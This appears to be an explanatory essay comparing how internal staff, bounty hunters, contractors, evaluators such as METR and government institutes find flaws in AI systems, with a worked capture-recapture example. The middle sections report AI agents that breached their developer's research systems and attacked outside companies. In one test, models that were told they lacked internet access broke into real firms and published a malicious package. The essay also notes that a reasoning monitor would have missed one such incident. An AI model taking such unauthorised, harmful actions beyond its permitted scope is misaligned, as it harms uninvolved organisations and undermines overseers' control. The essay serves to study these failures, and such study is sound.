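Some of the findings that agents failed to reproduce were real, because some test environments lacked the parts needed for a proper check. A false-positive rate below 1% would still be low compared with bug bounty reports. But OpenAI measured its own work and did not publish the total number of findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 53 issues were most of the serious ones or a small fraction.

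Staff can also look for flaws before customers are exposed to them. In Chromium, vulnerabilities that affected only development versions took 12 days to fix on average, compared with 81 days for those in released versions. In Firefox, the averages were 103 days for development versions and 74 for released ones. Finding a flaw early doesn't guarantee a quick repair, but a slow repair matters less if few people are using the software.

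OpenAI can also run automated attacks on each new model with a tool like its own GPT-Red. *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company also uses its models to look for excessive permissions and unintended connections between its internal systems. AI tools sort nearly all its security alerts before a person sees them, but people still make the high-impact decisions.

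Automated attackers tend to reword the same few tricks, so a company that counts successes could believe it had searched widely when its tool had spent most of its time on one weakness. The sprint's published figures cover code and computer systems, so they don't measure how well OpenAI's staff find jailbreaks.

Events in July 2026 give another reason to be cautious about relying on inside knowledge. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face first broke through OpenAI's own research systems, using unknown vulnerabilities and login details that had leaked online. OpenAI's staff could see far more of those systems than any outsider, but they had not closed the route in time. As far as is publicly known, no bounty hunter had warned the company either, although an outsider could have found the leaked login details.

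### Estimating what both sides have missed

A company could test these arguments by using the overlap between the flaws staff and outsiders find to estimate how many remain. This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose staff find 40 flaws in a product, outsiders find 25, and ten are on both lists. These numbers are invented. The estimated total is then 100:

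40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

The two groups have found 55 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 45 unfound. The estimate is rough, because chance could easily have made the overlap seven or 14 instead of ten. A standard 95% range for the total is about 60 to 130, which leaves anywhere from five to 75 flaws unfound. Outsiders also found 15 flaws that the company's staff had missed, which is what the company most needs to know when deciding whether to keep the bounty.

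Easy flaws can make this estimate far too low. Suppose the product has ten easy flaws and 300 hard ones. Both groups find all the easy ones. Staff find 10% of the hard ones and outsiders find 5%, so staff still report 40 flaws and outsiders 25. On average, 11.5 flaws will appear in both reports, and the formula gives a total of about 87, when the true number is 310.

Narrow scope causes a different error. Suppose half of the staff's 40 flaws are jailbreaks, which the bounty excludes. Outsiders then found ten of the staff's other 20 flaws, so the estimate for flaws in scope is 20 × 25 ÷ 10 = 50. Staff found 40% of those. The original total of 100 is right only if they also found 40% of the jailbreaks. If they found only 10%, there are 200 jailbreaks and 250 flaws altogether.

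Some bounty rules instead make the estimated total too high. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes easy and well-known flaws, so outsiders have no reason to report the ones that staff are most likely to have found, and the lists share fewer entries. The same happens when staff fix a flaw before outsiders start looking, because nobody can then find it a second time.

To avoid most of these problems, a company would need to run a deliberate test. It could freeze one version of a product, give staff and outsiders the same rules and the same two weeks, and fix only emergencies during the test. It would pay outsiders even for flaws that staff had also found, so that outsiders had no reason to leave those flaws unreported. Someone who did not know which group had sent each report would then decide which reports described the same flaw. Separate estimates for easy and hard flaws, and for each type,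 would be much more reliable than a single total.

Neither OpenAI's account of its sprint nor Anthropic's safeguards report gives the counts needed for this calculation. The closest is OpenAI's 37% figure for duplicates, which does not separate staff from outsiders and may include cases where OpenAI's own agents found the same flaw twice.

Browser data are better because Atefi and colleagues labelled reports as internal or external, linked duplicates to the original report, and published the cleaned data. A second person independently reported between 4% and 12% of the vulnerabilities, depending on the browser and the type of release. This low rate suggests that people mostly find different flaws, though quick repairs also reduce it. The lowest rate, 4%, was for development versions of Chromium, where engineers fixed flaws fastest and few outsiders were looking.

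### Incidents that no product tester could see

Some failures never reach a product, so outside researchers will not find them through a bounty programme. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Staff reviewed the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day they had identified three incidents, involving six of the runs.

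In separate tests, Anthropic asked three models to find secret information hidden in a simulated network and told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

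Customers using Claude could not have discovered these incidents, which took place in private test runs. One of the models was not on sale, and all of them lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products and says would have blocked the behaviour. A bounty hunter who gave the public version of Claude the same exercise would probably have seen it refuse. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

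However, the review, in which Anthropic relied on AI agents to search the records, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident dating from January. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, or 2%, that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

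This search was far larger than any group of outsiders could make, but it depended on Claude's judgement of other Claude models. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The search could have missed other cases for a similar reason.

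Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its testers had never set an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted area, a blind spot that only an accident revealed.

Once staff knew what to look for, they could turn the accident into a repeatable test. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Outsiders would struggle to make this comparison because it requires several models with their safeguards removed. Anthropic acknowledges uncertainty about how well the percentages predict behaviour outside a simulation.

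### Contractors, evaluators and government institutes

Many testers fit neither column of the comparison. They work for another organisation but have some of the access that employees have.

Companies hire security firms to attack or examine their systems. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) brought in CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done. In November, OpenAI recruited Cathedral, the start-up that had broken into Anthropic's systems a few weeks earlier. Cathedral's researchers will join OpenAI's staff in the next security sprint and use its models to look for weaknesses.

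Cathedral will see much more of OpenAI than it could have seen of Anthropic through a bounty, and engineers will be available to fix what it finds. But it will also have a reason to keep OpenAI happy. In TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, Cathedral's chief executive praises OpenAI for "setting an important example" by working with outside security firms. That may be true, but the praise would be more convincing from someone who had no partnership with OpenAI.

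Contractors can also introduce mistakes. Irregular gave Anthropic a wider range of tests than Anthropic could have built alone, but neither company noticed that the test environments were connected to the internet. When two organisations share responsibility for a test, each can assume that the other has checked it.

Independent evaluators such as METR have a different job, since a company may ask them to judge its conduct as well as its software. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, assessed how OpenAI's agents behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic has promised METR as much time as it needs, but under the agreement the company can still end the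 investigation by declining to renew.

This kind of access addresses the strongest objections to both bounties and internal teams. METR can read records that bounty hunters never see, and its staff do not depend on Anthropic for promotion. Its involvement helped even before the investigation began, because preparing material for it led Anthropic to the fourth incident. But a few evaluators lack the range of skills of a large crowd, and companies tend to call them in after something has gone wrong.

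Government institutes often test earlier. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards removed. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. Government testers can have the same kind of accident as a company's staff when they test a powerful model with few restraints.

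These institutes do not need a developer's money, and they can employ national security specialists whom a bounty might never attract. But OpenAI describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary. A developer that disliked an institute's findings could refuse it early access to the next model. The developer can do much less to stop people from testing a product already on sale.
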